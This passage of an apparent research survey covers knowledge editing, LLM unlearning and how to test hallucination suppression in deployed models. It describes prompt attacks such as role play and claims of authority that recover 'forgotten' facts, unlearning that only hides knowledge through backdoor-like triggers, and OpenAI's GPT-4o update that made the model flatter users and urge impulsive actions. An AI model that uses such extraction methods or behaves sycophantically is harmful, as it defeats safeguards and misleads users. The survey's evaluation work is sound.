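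Nobody has a list of everything a model stored in training, so the researchers estimate C₀ from a sample of ordinary inputs. They then multiply it by a constant, typically 15,000, that controls how strongly the edit protects old knowledge. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (six in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters).

After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, MEMIT scored 98.9% on efficacy, 88.6% on generalisation and 73.7% on specificity. Specificity was 83.5% before editing. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, scored about 50% on all three, which is chance level because each measure compares two probabilities.

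AlphaEdit aims to prevent damage to existing knowledge instead of weighing it against the edit. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, multiply each change by a projection matrix *P*, chosen so that

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

The change then has no effect on any key in K₀, which the researchers built from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, but this guarantee covers only the inputs in that sample. In the example with two neurons, suppose K₀ contains only the common key (1, 0). The projected change then depends only on the second neuron, so it leaves the common input unaffected but applies fully to the rare input (0, 1).

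Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100. AlphaEdit reached 98.9% efficacy, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT, and scores on six general language tests held up after 3,000 edits. But specificity, which measures whether neighbouring facts stay unchanged, fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. The neighbouring facts in CounterFact may not be in the sample of knowledge that AlphaEdit protects, and the method also allows changes along directions that the sample uses only slightly.

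Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit*", confirmed these main scores and then continued to 10,000 edits.

| Edits | Llama 3 8B efficacy | Llama 3 8B specificity | GPT-J efficacy | GPT-J specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8% | 89.5% | 15.7% | 83.4% |
| 2,000 | 99.3% | 69.0% | 99.8% | 75.7% |
| 5,000 | 49.0% | 49.5% | 48.3% | 51.4% |
| 10,000 | 69.4% | 52.9% | 97.8% | 62.2% |

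Suresh and Hariharan could not tell whether GPT-J's recovery was genuine or caused by a fault in the evaluation, so the drop at 5,000 edits may not mark a fixed limit. The evidence of lasting damage is stronger for Llama 3 8B. Its MMLU score fell from about 0.6 to about 0.1 by 10,000 edits, and it became worse at distinguishing requests it should refuse from harmless ones that sound sensitive.

How well AlphaEdit works also depends on the type of model. It worked well on Qwen2.5-3B, where specificity fell only from 84.0% to 80.0%, but it had almost no effect on Phi-3 and reached only 45.3% efficacy on Gemma 2 2B. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that Gemma 2 rescales the output of each feed-forward block before adding it to the residual stream, which breaks the method's assumption that a change to the weights produces a proportional change in the stream.

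### Facts that should change, and facts that should not

If Lionel Messi moves to a new team, the league he plays in may change too, but his mother does not. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested both kinds of fact with a benchmark called RippleEdits. For an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, it contains six kinds of test:

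- Logical generalisation: the new sibling should also have Prince as a sibling.
- Facts about the new answer: the professions of Prince's siblings should now include the new sibling's.
- Facts that lead to the subject: the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records should change, because Prince founded it.
- Other names: the edit should also apply to "Prince Roger Nelson".
- Preservation: Prince's real sister, Tyka Nelson, should still be a sibling.
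- Relation specificity: Prince's mother should stay the same.

The researchers counted only edits that had worked and only questions that relied on facts the model already knew. Even so, average scores for ROME, MEMIT and MEND (which uses a second network to calculate the weight change) ranged from 38% to 66% across models and types of fact. ROME did worst on the consequences of edits to well-known subjects. On GPT-J, it scored 53.8% for logical generalisation with randomly chosen subjects but 5.5% with popular ones.

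The most important measure of side effects is relation specificity, which tests whether other facts about the edited subject stay the same. On GPT-2 XL, ROME averaged 37.6%, MEMIT 39.1% and MEND 34.4%. The unmodified model had answered all of these questions correctly, so after an edit to one fact about a subject, it lost on average more than 60% of the tested facts that should have stayed the same. CounterFact showed a much smaller loss because it tests facts about other subjects.

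One possible reason is that the key in ROME's formula comes from the subject's name, so questions about Prince's siblings and Prince's mother produce almost the same key, and both receive nearly the full change. Step 3 protects the predictions after "Prince is a", but not each separate fact about him.

Cohen and colleagues also examined 200 wrong answers from the original LLaMA 7B after ROME edits. The model gave the old answer in 20.5% of cases and a wrong or unrelated one in 34.5%. In the other 45% it abstained, with text such as "unknown" or "a mystery", so damaged recall can be mistaken for caution.

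Stating the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better than editing the weights. With LLaMA, it scored 29 points higher than ROME on average. An instruction can change the answer without disturbing the stored knowledge, and prompting also did less harm in the steering experiments.

RippleEdits checks only facts that the researchers could connect to the edit in advance. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) points out that such tests don't reveal which other facts an update has unexpectedly corrupted. Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge this limit. For example, their benchmark doesn't test whether changing the capital of France affects the model's answer about the population of Poland, although it shouldn't.

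### Collapse after one edit or many

Some edits ruin a model. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) applied ROME edits one at a time, each to a fresh copy of the model, and counted those that raised perplexity above 1,000. They found 77 in GPT-2 XL, 85 in GPT-J and 21 in Llama 2 7B. The highest count, 85, is about 0.4% of the statements in CounterFact.

In the worst case for GPT-J, perplexity rose from 50 to more than 184,000. Accuracy on PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense, fell from 75.4% to 51.9%, and the model could no longer complete any of the passages in another test. In most of the harmful edits to the two GPT models, the subject was a single common word at the start of the prompt, such as "Canada" or "Minecraft".

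The usual specificity test can miss severe damage to a model's general ability. After an edit that attributed Apple's program Motion to Microsoft, GPT-2 XL got a perfect score for leaving an unrelated fact alone, but its perplexity was 6,275 and its PIQA score was close to chance. After another edit, it scored zero on the same test, while its perplexity and PIQA score stayed normal. Average scores also hide this kind of damage because it is rare.

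*KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reproduces the collapse with a one-token subject at the start of the prompt. The denominator in ROME's formula was below its normal range by a factor of about 1,000, which made the weight change too large by a similar factor.

Repeated edits cause further damage. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, edited GPT-2 XL and GPT-J one fact after another. At first, each new ROME edit succeeded, but the models slowly forgot earlier edits and got worse at general language tasks. Then, between 100 and 1,000 edits, a single edit made the model forget almost everything and fail at every task. MEMIT, also applied one fact at a time, lasted about 1,400 edits in GPT-J.

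With ROME, the edit that triggered the sudden failure also disabled a fresh model when the researchers made it the first edit. On average, such edits moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far as normal ones. The edit that disabled the model under MEMIT did no such harm when it came first. Gupta and colleagues suggest that spreading a change over several layers makes it less destabilising.

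*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a geometric explanation for why small edits can do disproportionate harm. A model uses some directions in its internal representations only weakly, so a change that is small overall can be large compared with the normal signal along one of those directions. The rarely active neuron in the two-neuron example is a similar weak point, because ROME pushes most of the side effect towards it.

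### Tests that make edits look better than they are

Many standard tests use teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct earlier words of an answer while it predicts the next one. Suppose the right answer is "Los Angeles" but the edited model would start with "San". The test supplies "Los", the model adds "Angeles", and the edit gets half the credit even though a user would never see that answer.

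*The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compares standard scores with scores under more realistic conditions. The table shows how often single edits to the chat version of Llama 2 7B succeeded on one question set, QAEdit.

| Method | Standard test | Realistic test |
|---|---|---|
| FT-M (a form of fine-tuning) | 100.0% | 61.1% |
| ROME | 95.5% | 58.5% |
| MEMIT | 92.9% | 55.2% |
| MEND | 94.2% | 33.3% |

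ROME scored only 41.1% on rephrased questions under realistic evaluation. *CRANE* (2026) reports a similar gap between teacher-forced and freely written answers in models that handle both images and text.

An edit that appears to succeed can also fail when the prompt is slightly reworded. Gupta and colleagues edited facts using questions, then tested the same facts with sentences for the model to complete. About 70% of the edits that had worked on the questions failed on the sentences. After one edit, GPT-2 XL gave 1904 as Martha Neumark's date of birth when asked directly, but completed "Martha Neumark was born on" with a date in 1869.

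Tests of specificity have a similar limitation. *Moir* (2026) notes that the usual test takes its unrelated facts from the same dataset as the edits, so it can't detect damage to other abilities. In earlier experiments cited by the paper, repeated MEMIT edits reduced mathematical problem-solving to zero, and editing lowered the share of programming models' code that was valid by up to 86 percentage points.

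### Editing real hallucinations

In *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) criticise existing datasets of edits for not checking that a model hallucinates an answer before the edit. Such a dataset may contain nothing that the model gets wrong.

Fang and colleagues' results on ZsRE, a set of true facts in question form, show the problem. Llama 3 8B scored 37% before any editing, so a method that corrected only half of the model's errors and spoiled none of its correct answers would score about 68%. CounterFact has the opposite problem, because its edits replace true answers with false ones. Success there shows that a method can change an answer, but not that it can correct a wrong one.

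Huang and colleagues built HalluEditBench to test editing on errors that models actually make. It measures efficacy, generalisation, specificity (which they call locality), portability (whether the model can reason from the corrected fact) and robustness (whether the correction holds up under pressure). Suppression also needs to be tested on such errors. A test that includes many questions the model already answers correctly can't show how many hallucinations an intervention removes unless the results for those questions are reported separately.

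More recent work shows that some methods cause far less damage, though they have drawbacks. *MedKIT* (2026) tests ways of adding medical knowledge to models. In its tests, MEMIT and AlphaEdit strongly affected neighbouring facts and damaged general abilities. GRACE, MEMOIR and WISE, which store new information in added components, left neighbouring facts almost unchanged and usually preserved general abilities better.

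A method that hardly alters the model may also produce corrections that don't generalise. *CRANE* reports this trade-off in models that reason in writing before they answer. Fine-tuning changed the weights enough for a correction to generalise, but it also destroyed the format of the reasoning. GRACE and a method that puts the new fact in the prompt avoided that damage, but their corrections did not generalise.

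### Knowing where a fact is doesn't show where to edit it

ROME begins by tracing which layers matter for recalling facts, and Meng and colleagues found that edits to GPT-2 XL worked best in roughly the layers that tracing identified. However, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports that a fact can also be changed by editing layers other than the one where tracing locates it, and that the tracing results did not help identify the best layer for replacing a stored fact. The choice of layer predicted an edit's success far better than the tracing results did.

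The paper also covers other editing goals, including erasing a fact and amplifying it. For one of these goals, the tracing results were somewhat related to success, but the choice of layer still predicted it much better. The two findings are compatible if middle layers are good places to edit most facts, whatever tracing shows for a particular fact.

Tracing changes the model's internal states and measures the effect on the answer, yet it was a poor guide to editing. The search for H-Neurons relies only on correlations, so it gives even less reason to assume that the selected neurons are the best ones to suppress.

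### From a fact to a tendency

To edit a fact with ROME, a researcher must first choose the new answer. To change the Space Needle's city, for example, the researcher searches for a value that makes the model produce "Paris". No single value would correct a tendency to hallucinate, because the right response differs from one kind of question to another. Switching off a neuron removes its influence on every answer but doesn't supply the right response to any of them.

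Researchers can also list a fact's neighbours. CounterFact provides about ten prompts about similar subjects for a typical edit, and RippleEdits generates questions from a database of relations. For a tendency, the nearest equivalent is every question the model currently answers correctly, along with every story and document task that depends on the same neurons. A tester can only sample from these, and the choice of sample can greatly affect the result. In RippleEdits, ROME looked fairly precise on questions about other people, but questions about the same person revealed heavy losses.

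Methods such as AlphaEdit may also be less useful against a tendency, because they need the target's inputs to differ from the inputs they protect. In a block with two neurons, suppose some correct answers have the key (1, 0) and others have the key (0, 1). Protecting both leaves no direction in which to change *W*, so the hallucinations stay the same. Real blocks have thousands of neurons and therefore more possible directions, but few would remain if the same gate served both correct and false answers.

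Suppression is safer than editing in one respect. Zeroing a neuron can remove only what that neuron was adding, whereas ROME's formula doesn't limit the size of the change. The sudden collapses came from exceptionally large changes, so their frequency is weak evidence of what would happen after switching off a few H-Neurons. The two methods are more comparable if an operator steers strongly or suppresses many neurons.

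## What unlearning shows about removal and its measurement

Suppressing hallucination is more like unlearning than fact editing, because the aim is to stop a model from producing something rather than to give it a new answer. Developers want to use unlearning to remove private details, copyrighted books and hazardous knowledge. Researchers have found that a model can score as if it had forgotten something it still retains, so there is reason to be cautious about a falling hallucination score too.

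### A loss for forgetting and a loss for keeping

Most methods train the model on two sets of data. The forget set contains what the model should lose, and the retain set contains examples on which its behaviour should stay the same. Training minimises

L_forget + λ × L_retain

which is another case of a target loss plus a preservation loss. L_retain is usually the model's prediction error on the retain set, or its KL divergence from the original model there. The methods differ mainly in L_forget.

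Gradient ascent is ordinary training in reverse. If *p* is the probability the model gives to a text in the forget set, gradient ascent minimises log *p*, which has no lower limit. Cutting *p* from 0.5 to 0.01 lowers the loss by 3.9. Cutting it to 0.0001 lowers the loss by another 4.6, although the model had already almost stopped producing the text. The weights therefore keep changing, and other output gets worse. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) attributes a significant loss of other knowledge to gradient ascent. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports that models treated with the existing methods it tested gave mostly nonsensical replies about the forgotten material.

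Negative preference optimisation (NPO) puts a floor under the loss. Let *r* be the current probability of a forget-set answer divided by its original probability. The loss is

(2/β) × log(1 + r^β)

where β is a positive constant. As *r* approaches 0, so does the loss, and the push fades. With β at 1, an answer at 1% of its original probability gets only about 2% of the push that gradient ascent would give it. This gentleness has a price, since *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) found that gradient ascent removes the targeted data more strongly. NPO can still wreck a model. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, an online report on publicly released models, found two NPO versions too incoherent for anyone to measure how often they refused harmful requests.

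Representation misdirection (RMU) changes the activations at a chosen layer. If *h* is the activation vector in the changed model and *h₀* the one in the original, its two losses are

L_forget = ‖h − cu‖² and L_retain = ‖h − h₀‖²

where *u* is a fixed random direction and *c* sets its length. Forget-set text then produces much the same meaningless vector whatever it says, and later layers have little to work with. Harmless text with similar activations may go the same way.

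A model that has lost a fact may hallucinate a replacement instead of abstaining. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft used RMU to unlearn facts about Nikolai Abilov, an invented novelist. When asked about his genre, the model hallucinated that he was a renowned author of books on computer programming.

Some methods train the model to reply "I don't know". One of these, IDK-AP, had a serious side effect in the report on public models. The original Llama model refused 98% of harmful prompts, and the IDK-AP version refused none.

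### How the benchmarks score forgetting

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses 200 invented authors, with 20 questions about each. Because the authors don't exist, researchers can train one model on all 200 and another on only those outside the forget set. The second model shows how the first should behave after perfect unlearning. *MUSE* (2024) uses real text and has GPT-4 write questions that nobody could answer from common knowledge alone. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses 3,668 multiple-choice questions as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge.

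| Benchmark | What the model should forget | How it scores forgetting | What the model should keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Facts about 2, 10 or 20 of the invented authors | Resemblance to a model that never saw those authors | Facts about the other invented authors, real authors and the world |
| MUSE | Harry Potter books or BBC news | Overlap with the original wording and with correct answers | Answers about a retained set of texts |
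| WMDP | Hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity | Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | Accuracy on MMLU |

The WMDP and MUSE rows follow the description in *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026). MUSE also tests whether an outsider could tell that a text was in the training data.

TOFU's main score, forget quality, is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with the one never trained on the authors. A score of 0.99 means that the test detected no difference between the two models, not that 99% of the facts are gone. When the forget set covers two authors, it has only 40 questions, and a test that small can miss a large difference.

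None of the methods that Maini and colleagues tried in 2024 unlearned effectively. Newer methods score far better. Gupta and colleagues applied six of them to the same small Llama model. SimNPO and AltPO are variants of NPO, while SPUL and ICUL work through the prompt without changing the weights. Model utility combines the scores on everything the model should keep.

| Method | Forget quality, 2 authors | Forget quality, 20 authors | Model utility, 20 authors |
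|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.942 | 0.494 |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.984 | 0.529 |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.994 | 0.495 |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.581 | 0.496 |
| SPUL | 0.266 | 0.001 | 0.228 |
| ICUL | 0.405 | 0.006 | 0.445 |

The result depends heavily on the choice of measure. When the number of authors to be forgotten rose from 2 to 20, SPUL's forgetting score on the accuracy measure its developers used hardly changed (64.1% and 59.5%), but its forget quality fell almost to zero.

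### Damage close to the target

A general benchmark can miss damage to knowledge closely related to the target because it averages over many unrelated subjects. MMLU, for example, covers 57 subjects. If unlearning hazardous cybersecurity knowledge lowered a model's score on ordinary computer security by 40 points and affected nothing else, an equally weighted average would fall by 0.7 points, which most people would ignore. A retain set of ordinary security questions would show the full 40-point drop.

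*Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) looked for such losses with automatically generated questions. In the worst case, the unlearned model gave irrelevant or nonsensical replies to 98.7% of the questions, although the original model could answer them. The generator was designed to find weak spots, so this figure doesn't measure how often ordinary questions would fail. But the same kinds of model had looked nearly undamaged on standard benchmarks.

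General benchmarks that use multiple-choice questions can also miss harm to a model's written answers. Harabor, Ye and colleagues found this when they steered 16 models in *Ghost Hunt*, and Izawa and colleagues saw something similar with MMLU.

Wang Min's (2026) Chinese newspaper article *删了聊天记录，大模型就真的忘了吗？* ("If you delete the chat history, has the model really forgotten?") describes a benchmark from Hefei University of Technology with 1,000 invented people, each with a generated portrait. When a model treated with an existing unlearning method was asked which city one of these people lived in, it repeated a single word over and over. It gave the same word when asked for the hair colour visible in a photo. This model would have scored well on a test that counted only leaked private details. The researchers therefore score coherence separately, and ask about visible details in the photos of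 both the people the model was meant to forget and those it was meant to remember.

For hallucination, the questions closest to the target are those about obscure subjects that the model answers correctly. In the earlier example of a gate based on familiarity, the first correct answer lost was about the little-known scientist. A retain set of easy trivia would not include that scientist, so the repair would appear to have no side effects.

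Testers also need nearby questions that were not used in training. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* set aside 400 such examples, on the grounds that no developer could train on everything a model should keep.

### Unlearning through internal features

A few researchers have tried to make models unlearn by changing internal features directly, which is closer to suppressing H-Neurons. In work listed by MATS, a research training programme, changing several sparse-autoencoder features at once could remove several topics, but with side effects similar to RMU's or larger. In *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) were more optimistic about a method that fixes the value of chosen features only under certain conditions. This fits the steering results, where conditional interventions also did less harm than constant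 ones.

How researchers choose the components to train also matters. *Robust Unlearning via Mechanistic Localizations* reports that training only components with a known role in recalling facts had fewer side effects than unrestricted training, and that the unlearning held up better when the question format changed. Its successor, *Mechanistic Unlearning*, found that robustness differed starkly between methods of locating the components. These results are more encouraging than those from editing, where tracing a fact did not help to choose the layer. But the better results depended on knowing what the components do, which a search for H-Neurons doesn't establish.

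### Hidden knowledge and removed knowledge

Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger proposed a test in 2024 for whether unlearning removes knowledge or only hides it. They took facts that a model was supposed to have forgotten, retrained the model on some of them, and asked about the others. Nobody could infer the second group from the first, so a model that had lost the facts should still have failed. According to Xinzhiyuan's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘* (2026), a Chinese news report, accuracy returned to 88% of its level before unlearning.

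A comment under *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* describes a check on the retraining test. The researchers trained name and birthday pairs into one set of layers, then applied gradient ascent only to other layers. The test recovered the facts, as it should have, because the layers that held them were unchanged.

Feng, Xu and colleagues, in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, argue that some recovery tests add substantial new information to the model and so re-teach what it had lost. They also found that results vary a lot between tasks. Deeb and Roger's design avoids the re-teaching problem if the facts are independent of one another. Real facts are often connected, and *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) found that a model can use related knowledge to infer a fact that seems to have been erased.

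Two models can produce the same outputs and still differ internally. *Bitter lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, an online essay about an earlier paper, describes two models trained to copy a third that had never learned a certain capability. One started from weights that already encoded the capability, and the other from random weights. Both ended up with the same outputs, but when the researchers then taught them the capability, the first learned it quickly and the second slowly.

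Shone and Dunlap looked for surviving knowledge in models that others had released after unlearning the cybersecurity part of WMDP. They compared each neuron with its counterpart in the original model to see how the unlearning methods lowered accuracy. They describe some of the mechanisms as similar to backdoors, which are hidden responses to a trigger. According to Xinzhiyuan, the trigger is text about cybersecurity, which disrupts the model's computation. Other methods let the answer form and suppress it close to the output.

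The news report also says that some of the models scored close to 25%, the result expected from guessing, when they had to choose a letter from A to D. When the researchers compared the probabilities of the written answers to the same questions, 14 of 23 models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning. Reversing the change in a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons made several models rank some correct answers first again.

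The models did score low on the multiple-choice test, and blocking dangerous answers has some value even if the knowledge remains. But most of the models still had the knowledge, so the low score was not proof of removal.

Gupta and colleagues tested whether changing only the prompt could bring back forgotten facts, in work described for a general audience in Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (November 2026). They tested the four methods that change a model's weights, using the 40 questions about two authors the models had been made to forget. A second model wrote eight kinds of prompt for each question, such as role play or a claim of authority, and rewrote those that failed. A third model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the answer it revealed, and the researchers counted any score above 0.2 as a success.

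The prompts succeeded in 72.8% of cases against NPO, 74.7% against SimNPO, 75.3% against AltPO and 84.3% against RMU. Without unlearning, the rate was 87.5%. Even the prompts that asked the question directly succeeded in 77.5 to 82.5% of cases. SimNPO's forget quality of 0.999 is therefore weak evidence about whether a user could extract the facts.

These rates probably overstate how much knowledge survived. One of the researchers checked ten replies by hand and disagreed with the automatic verdict on three. In one, the model described an author's parents, a florist and a game developer, as an architect and a journalist, and the scoring model scored this answer 0.739. A model never trained on these authors could invent similar answers, so its success rate would be a better baseline than zero.

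When the same questions were asked in seven other languages without special prompting, only 33 of 1,116 replies revealed the answer. The rate was 10% in German and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. These figures may be too low, because replies were scored by word overlap with a reference answer. If the references were in English, a correct reply in another script would share almost no words with them.

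Knowledge can also resurface without any special prompt. Many tests check only the reply a model gives when it always picks the most probable token, but deployed models usually sample. *Leak@k* reports that supposedly forgotten information reliably reappears under ordinary sampling. If each reply has a 5% chance of revealing a fact, the chance that at least one of 20 replies reveals it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

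Compression can have a similar effect. Developers often store weights with fewer digits to save memory, and *Reversing unlearning with compression techniques* cites a 2024 finding that a common form of this compression restores a substantial part of the forgotten knowledge. For example, if unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.49 and both values round to 0.5, compression erases the change.

In the report on publicly released models, removing the refusal direction from one RMU variant did not restore its knowledge of hazardous biology, and the confidence interval ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 percentage points. The failure of one recovery method doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) concludes that no standard evaluation reliably separates suppressed behaviour from genuine forgetting.

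### What a lower hallucination score could mean

Suppose that suppressing some neurons cuts a model's false answers on a trivia benchmark from 30% to 15%. The model may have become less likely to invent answers in general, or only its responses to short trivia questions may have changed. The following measurements would help distinguish between these possibilities.

| Measurement | If the tendency is weaker | If only the test behaviour changed |
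|---|---|---|
| The same facts in short, long and multiple-choice questions | Fewer false answers wherever the model can abstain | Fewer false answers only in the original format |
| Twenty sampled replies to each question | Few of the replies are inventions | The most probable reply abstains, but many others invent |
| The probability of answering or declining, over many wordings | Declining stays more probable | Answering becomes more probable again after rewording |
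| Brief retraining on false answers about one subject, then questions on others | Hallucination returns slowly | Hallucination returns almost at once |

The retraining test needs comparison models, because training on false answers would make almost any model hallucinate more. One is the original model, and another is a copy that abstains as often as the edited model because of an instruction in its prompt. That copy has certainly kept the tendency to hallucinate, so testers would remove the instruction before the final questions.

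Shone and Dunlap's comparison of written answers doesn't apply directly to hallucination. A model that ranks the correct answer first has kept the knowledge. But if testers force a model to name the manufacturer of a medicine that doesn't exist, it will rank some invented name first, even if it would normally decline to answer. The informative comparison is between the probability of giving any name and the probability of declining.

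The standard for removing hallucination can also be lower in one respect than the standard for removing hazardous knowledge. Few users try to make a model give them false answers, whereas someone who wants hazardous knowledge will search for a prompt that elicits it. A remaining tendency to hallucinate may be acceptable if it stays suppressed through ordinary rewording, sampling, compression and retraining.

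### Hallucination has no forget set

Unlearning starts with something to delete, such as a book or a list of facts. Most hallucinations have no such source. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, which it probably generated as it answered rather than learned from three documents.

A developer could collect a model's false answers and use them as a forget set, but suppressing one answer makes the others slightly more probable, including the other false ones. If a model spreads its guesses evenly over 365 dates and unlearning completely removes one wrong date, the chance of a false answer stays above 99.7%. Common misconceptions are an exception because they appear in training documents, so unlearning might remove the error at its source.

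Hallucination also has no equivalent of TOFU's second model. Researchers can train a model without data on two invented authors, but they can't train one that doesn't hallucinate by leaving out documents, which would, if anything, give the model more gaps to fill. Forget quality therefore has no counterpart, and testers have to decide the right response to each question.

The nearest parallel in unlearning is knowledge that is harmful only in combination. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) points out that a model may combine harmless pieces of information for a harmful purpose, and that removing those pieces would damage beneficial uses. A hallucinated birthday likewise draws on things the model needs, such as the format of a date. Anthropic raises a similar concern about GRAM, an experimental method that prepares a model during training for later removal of knowledge.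 A dangerous skill may overlap so closely with ordinary knowledge that no method, including GRAM, could remove the skill without harming that knowledge.

Developers who lack a forget set can instead train the model to abstain on questions it should decline. The Hefei researchers do something similar with private details. They train one set of weight changes on "I don't know" replies and another on knowledge to keep, then discard the larger changes in the first set that conflict with the second. This works if forgetting and keeping rely mostly on different weights, which may not be true if one gate lets through both correct and false answers.

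## Testing and operating the change in a deployed model

No developer appears to have publicly reported switching off hallucination neurons or features in a product. Mila claims only that its method is ready for deployment, not that a product uses it. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, names monitoring models for misaligned behaviour and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour as the two main practical uses of such internal signals at Anthropic. An operator who wanted to suppress hallucination units would therefore have to base its tests on laboratory experiments and experience with other kinds of model update.

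### How deployment differs from an experiment

Unlike researchers running an experiment, the operator of a public chatbot does not choose the questions or know the correct answers. People ask about subjects that no benchmark covers, and usually nobody checks the replies, so a rise in false answers could go unnoticed for a long time.

Conversations also last longer than most tests. An early mistake stays in the context, where the model may build on it. Damage can also accumulate. Herbster and colleagues saw replies under fixed steering become less coherent over ten turns.

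Small drops in reliability compound when a model uses tools, such as a search engine or a program that edits files, over many steps. If a task takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes 82% of tasks without an error. At 98% per step, it completes 67%. The extra failures may be refusals rather than false statements, since a model that declines to say which file to open also stops the task.

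Developers update their models often. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) mentions five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, each involving new training. An operator would have to repeat the tests after each update.

A drop in accuracy that looks negligible in a test can affect many people once the model is deployed. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If each of them asked one factual question a week, a one-percentage-point drop in accuracy would mean 5 million fewer correct answers every week.

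### A side effect that passed the tests

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o passed pre-release tests but made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update came from ordinary training and did not target neurons.

OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An operator who suppresses neurons in the same release as other changes should test the combination as well as the suppression alone.

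The update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' response. It had hallucination evaluations but used them more to track progress than to block launches. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative.

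User ratings could be just as misleading for a change that suppresses hallucination. A user who doesn't know the answer can't easily tell a fluent false reply from a true one, and may give a thumbs-down to a justified "I don't know".

OpenAI's update reached all users on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's background instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours. An operator who scales neurons while the model runs could undo their edit faster by setting the scaling factor alpha back to 1. If the operator has saved the edit in the weights, they have to redeploy the old model to undo it.

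### A test plan

The basic comparison is to run the original model and the changed one on the same questions with the same settings. Some answers will differ by chance because of sampling, and running the original model twice shows how many.

Running the original model a second time also prevents a selection error. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 200 questions correctly. Testers ask each question once, collect the 100 or so that the model got wrong, and try the changed model on only those. Even if the change did nothing, about 50 of the answers would now be right. The fair comparison is with a fresh run of the original model on the same 100 questions.

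Several controls help to show what caused any difference:

- **Random neurons.** Testers suppress the same number of neurons in the same layers, ideally ones that normally contribute about as much to the residual stream, and repeat this with several random sets.
- **Zero strength.** The intervention software runs but changes nothing. Vankadaru and colleagues included this control, which can expose faults in the software.
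- **An instruction to abstain.** The original model gets a prompt that makes it decline about as often as the changed one. If it does equally well, there is little reason to alter the neurons.

Testers should also try several strengths, such as alpha values of 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, because damage can appear suddenly between two settings. They should choose the strength using one set of questions and report results on another.

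The results need to be separate for each kind of request, since a gain on one can hide a loss on another.

| Request | Example | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Known fact | A question the original model usually answers correctly, including some on obscure subjects | Correct answers, false answers and abstentions |
| Unknown fact | The manufacturer of a made-up medicine | Abstentions and inventions |
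| False premise | The colour of a cat's feathers | Corrections, acceptances and refusals |
| Document-based | The new chief executive named in a supplied press release | Answers that follow the document, contradict it or abstain |
| Creative | A story set in an invented town | Completed stories and refusals, with ratings of quality and variety |
| Long-form | A biography of a scientist | The number of claims and the share that are false |

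The operator should also test the change on harmful requests, valid corrections from users, long conversations and tasks that use tools, because it could affect all of these.

Every results table needs a separate column for abstentions. Someone also has to read a sample of the replies, because a strong statistical effect can hide worse answers, as it did in Vicentino's replication.

### How many questions a test needs

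Suppose an operator wants to detect a fall in accuracy from 80% to 79%. The usual standard is a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If each model answers a different random set of questions, the number needed per model is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies and 7.85 comes from the chosen error rates. With 0.80 and 0.79, *n* is about 25,600.

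Giving both models the same questions needs far fewer, because questions that both get right or both get wrong no longer add noise. If *c* is the share of questions on which correctness changes and *d* is the net change in accuracy, then

n = 7.85 × (c − d²) / d²

With *c* at 0.04 and *d* at 0.01, about 3,100 questions are enough. In a typical result, the changed model would lose about 78 correct answers and gain 47. If random sampling raised the share of changed answers to 10%, the test would need about 7,800 questions.

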